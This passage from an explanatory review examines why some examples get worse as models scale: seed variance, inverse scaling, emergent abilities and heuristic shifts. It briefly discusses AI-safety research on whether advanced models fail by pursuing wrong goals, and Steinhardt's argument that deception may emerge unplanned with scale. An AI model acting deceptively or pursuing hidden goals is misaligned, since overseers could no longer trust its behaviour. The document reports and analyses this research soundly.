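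Finetuning noise depends on the task as well as the model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) finetuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs gave the same answer on about 98% of SST-2 examples and 96% of QQP examples. On COPA, a small dataset where the model chooses between two options, they gave the same answer on only 68%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Zhou and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results cannot confirm that finetuning variance grows with size.

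### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split error in a similar way in their AI safety paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model's errors are fully consistent and 1 when they are all random.

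To study the effect of size, the researchers tested Qwen3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each model answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of sample questions in the prompt. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty.

Accuracy rose with model size in every group. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

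*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the claim about size, arguing that the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise and that Gemma 3's variance share falls with size in four of the five groups of questions. In the current version of their online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They have stronger evidence that the variance share rises when models reason for longer.

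A rising variance share also does not mean that a model's answers have become less consistent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the raw data from the Hot Mess study and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. In the BERT results, for example, total variance fell slightly, from 0.053 for MINI to 0.050 for LARGE, but its share of the error rose from 21% to 31% because bias fell much more.

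The BERT and Qwen3 studies measure different kinds of randomness, so their results are separate findings. Zhong and colleagues retrained their models with new seeds. Hägele and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and varied only the prompt and the random sampling of its answers. A finetuned BERT classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so repeated sampling would show no variance, however much its answers depend on the training seed. Conversely, if a Qwen3 model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, the error counts as entirely systematic under the Hot Mess measure, even if another training run would have produced a model that gets the question right.

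## What later work says about scaling and emergent abilities

Zhong and colleagues tested only BERT, on three classification tasks. Later studies report similar losses in image classifiers, in models that answer questions about images, and in much larger language models. None of these studies trained dozens of models at each size, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of size. They do suggest reasons for some of the losses.

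### Losses on images

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, studied image classifiers one test image at a time. For each image, they plotted the chance that a classifier labels it correctly against the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set. On many images the two rise together, but on some the chance falls as overall accuracy rises. One such photograph, labelled "Dalmatian", shows a dog with a soccer ball. Only the more accurate classifiers recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to choose the correct label.

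Ambiguous images like this one explain only some of the losses. To show this, the researchers built CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They started from a related collection and kept only the images that CLIP, a stronger model, labelled correctly, which removed most ambiguous and mislabelled ones. From each class they took the 100 images on which the network ResNet-18 lost the most accuracy as it improved overall.

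Classifiers that do better on one image dataset usually do better on a related one too. CIFAR-10-Neg reverses this trend. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg falls by about 20 points. This is expected for ResNet-18, since the researchers chose images on which it gets worse as its CIFAR-10 accuracy rises. But DenseNet-121, which they didn't use to choose the images, shows the same fall, so the losses are not just due to chance in a few training runs.

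These experiments varied training time, not model size. When classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, accuracy fell on far fewer examples, and the classifiers improved on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improved on CIFAR-10. Pretraining can't fully prevent such declines, though, because every model in the BERT study was pretrained and the larger ones still did worse on some examples.

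The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022, identified 11 tasks on which larger language models do worse overall. When Wei, Kim and colleagues tested still larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), performance on most of these tasks fell as model size increased and then recovered.

### Vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for cases where larger vision-language models, which answer questions about images, do worse than smaller ones on ordinary benchmarks. They gave the same 29,386 questions to 19 models from four families, with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Within each family, they compared every pair of sizes on every category with at least 20 questions, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right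 in a category than the larger one.

This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of the strongest cases, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters got 84% of 150 jigsaw questions right, while one with 32 billion got 62%. Bad labels explain only a minority of the losses. Three authors checked 127 questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, and judged by majority vote that 84% were real errors.

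Many of the 375 cases could still be due to chance. The p-value is below 0.05 in 133 of them, but if size made no difference, chance alone could produce up to about 520 such results in 10,434 comparisons. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the 375 cases, 54 remain significant. Correcting over all 10,434 comparisons is fairer, because the researchers searched all of them to find the cases, and it leaves only 16. By the same test in the other direction, the larger model is reliably ahead in 2,478 comparisons.

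Reruns also show that a lead of five questions can mean little. The researchers repeated six of their strongest cases on different hardware, with the same questions and prompts. The smaller model stayed ahead every time, but its lead changed by up to 11 questions.

Even the 16 strongest results don't meet the BERT study's standard, because each family has only one trained model of each size, and the differences might not recur if the models were retrained. Models in a family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images.

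Agreement between families partly makes up for this. Thirteen categories produced cases in at least three of the four families, and one, which includes questions about which way a camera moved, produced them in all four. But each category had many chances to qualify, because the eight InternVL3.5 models alone form 28 pairs. Cases also became rare when Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest model in each family with the largest, with the smaller one ahead by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Some released models are clearly worse than smaller ones in the same family at certain kinds of question, but the evidence that size is the cause is weak.

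Part of the effect depends on the prompt. The original prompts asked for an answer without reasoning. When the researchers told both models to think step by step, 96 of the 375 cases remained, and in 101 the larger model led by at least five questions. These changes probably overstate the benefit of reasoning, since effects selected partly by luck tend to shrink when measured again. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 cases. Close to half the cases remained on two benchmarks that mainly test perception, compared with 8% on the main test of university-level knowledge.

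### Long answers and brief ones

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) argues that large models make mistakes by writing too much. Hakim tested 31 language models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of 70 billion or more. On 115 problems (7.7%), the small models' average accuracy was more than five percentage points higher, with a mean lead of 28.4 points.

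Hakim used the same answers to select the problems and to measure the lead. Neither the methods nor the appendices include a random baseline like the one in the BERT study. False alarms are likely because the group of large models is small. The group has 11 models according to an appendix, but the full list contains only four with 70 billion parameters or more.

Suppose every model, whatever its size, has an 80% chance of solving a problem, and the models fail independently. Two or more of the four large models will fail on 18% of problems, which puts their average on those problems at 50% or less while the small models stay near 80%. Chance alone would then create a gap of about 30 points. Hakim's significance tests do not rule this out, because they compare the two groups on problems that were selected because the small models did better on them. The 7.7% is therefore not an estimate of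 the decaying fraction.

In a second, more informative experiment, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, once with the usual prompt and once with a request for a brief answer.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The large models moved ahead on problems from a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark, but the gap barely changed on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

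Hakim concludes that long answers cause the errors, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. One is selection, because if the large models were unlucky on some of these problems the first time, the gap should shrink with any new prompt. Another is the answer format. The brief prompt asked for a letter, while the usual multiple-choice prompt did not. Hakim cut responses off at 512 tokens and scored unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to score. A check of 200 responses found that the scoring program read 98.5% of them correctly, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Hakim also describes the two-thirds reduction as an upper bound, because the four large models had an unusually wide gap to begin with.

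Still, the same large models failed many problems with one prompt but solved them with another, so some measured losses come from prompting and not from lost ability. That explanation does not apply to the BERT study, because its classifiers take no instructions and output only a label.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly at some scale. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss emergence, but they separate gains from losses, which suggests one way it could arise. If gains and losses cancel out, average performance stays flat while many individual examples change.

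Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report a pattern of this kind. They tested 56 language models on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Accuracy stays flat until the computation used in training reaches about 3 × 10²² operations, and then it climbs steeply. To see what happens below this threshold, they sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each answer as

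score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct option, as a share of the probability it gives to all the options. The score is 0 if the model is certain of the correct option and −1 if it gives that option no probability.

Below the threshold, scores on the easiest questions rise with scale and then fall, while scores on the hardest fall and then begin to rise. The two trends roughly cancel, so the average hardly moves. Near the threshold, scores on the easiest questions start to rise again. With both groups rising, the average jumps. Five other tasks show the same pattern, some more clearly than others.

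Wu and Lo suggest that, on the hard questions, models first learn a misleading cue and only later learn to disregard it. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the negation.

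The sorting itself could produce part of the pattern. A question's difficulty is its average score among the models below the threshold, and these are the same models that show the opposite trends. If they are mostly guessing, the "easy" group will include questions they happened to guess right, and the "hard" group will include questions they happened to guess wrong. Confident guesses affect the average most. So if mid-sized models below the threshold guess more confidently than the rest, sorting alone would make scores rise and then fall with model size on easy questions, and fall and then rise on hard ones.

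Some of the paper's own examples fit this explanation. They come from three Pythia models, which share the same training data and differ in size:

| Question group | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest: what is made from cacao seeds? | 37% | 71% | 32% |
| Hardest: what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface? | 11% | 2% | 18% |

Each percentage is the probability a model gave to the correct option. The middle model is the most extreme on both questions, and the largest is closest to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Wu and Lo picked these questions to illustrate their pattern, so the examples show only that the sorting explanation is possible.

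The paper's additional checks give mixed evidence. The same procedure produced no opposite trends on three tasks where performance improves steadily with scale, so sorting does not create them automatically. But small models probably guess less on those tasks, so luck would affect the sorting less. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share, the falling stretches disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked. When they used accuracy, the rise and fall on easy questions remained, but the hard questions no longer had a clear U-shape. A better test would sort the questions with one set of small models and plot the scores of another. Without that test, cancelling trends are a plausible explanation for some flat averages, but their true size is unknown.

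### Training runs that succeed or fail

A sudden jump can also come from plotting only one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low.

The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. Suppose it goes from 35% to 45%, 55% and 65% over four sizes. Most runs fail at the first two sizes and most succeed at the last two, so a study with one model per size is likely to show a jump, at a point that depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and training settings, some seeds gave an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight line. However, highly successful runs first appeared when the models had three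 layers, which suggests a minimum size for learning the task, though most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

Another explanation for emergence is all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 90% of the time will get the whole answer right only about 1.5% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 99% per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 67% of the time. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. But the two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss, which changes smoothly, so scoring can't be the full explanation for this task.

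Average performance can fall with size while successful runs become more accurate. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell over part of the range as four-layer models became wider, then recovered. Accuracy rose throughout among runs that scored at least 50%, but fewer runs reached that level. Suppose 80% of narrow models succeed with 80% accuracy, 60% of wide models succeed with 90% accuracy, and failed runs score zero. The average then falls from 64% to 54%.

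The same could happen on a single BERT example. Instance accuracy is an average over seeds, so it can fall with model size because fewer large models learn the relevant skill, even if those that learn it use it better. A small loss in every large model could produce the same average, but researchers could tell the two cases apart using the published predictions for each run.

To study larger models without repeating their pretraining, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random reinitialisations per mixture (20 for some of the results on the larger model). When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter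 models all scored around 25% or higher.

Random guessing gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. This is a modest skill, and resetting the last layers only approximates independent pretraining. The result shows that clusters can occur in a real language model, but not that they explain emergent abilities in general.

### Simple and complex heuristics

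Jacob Steinhardt, last author on the BERT study, argued in a 2021 commentary, *On the Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, that greater scale can bring qualitatively new behaviour that nobody designed, including harmful behaviour. His 2023 post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, proposes two principles for predicting such behaviour. First, if an ability would help a model lower its training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if there is little sign of it now. Second, as models grow and learn from more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

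The second principle could explain some decaying examples, although the BERT study did not test this. A small model might use a simple heuristic, such as labeling a pair of sentences as contradictory whenever the second contains "not", and get some pairs right by accident. A larger model that considers the whole sentence will do better overall but may misjudge a few of those pairs. Similarly, weaker classifiers get the Dalmatian photograph right because they miss the ball.

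A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a larger model can also learn the wrong rule. They trained models to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main one. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving "does" gives a correct question. Models with three layers got about 70% of such sentences right. With six layers, most runs got 100%, but some got 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time.

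Zhong and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in their decaying examples, so any such heuristics in BERT are not obvious. Researchers could use the published predictions to test directly whether examples that a simple rule gets right decay more often than others.
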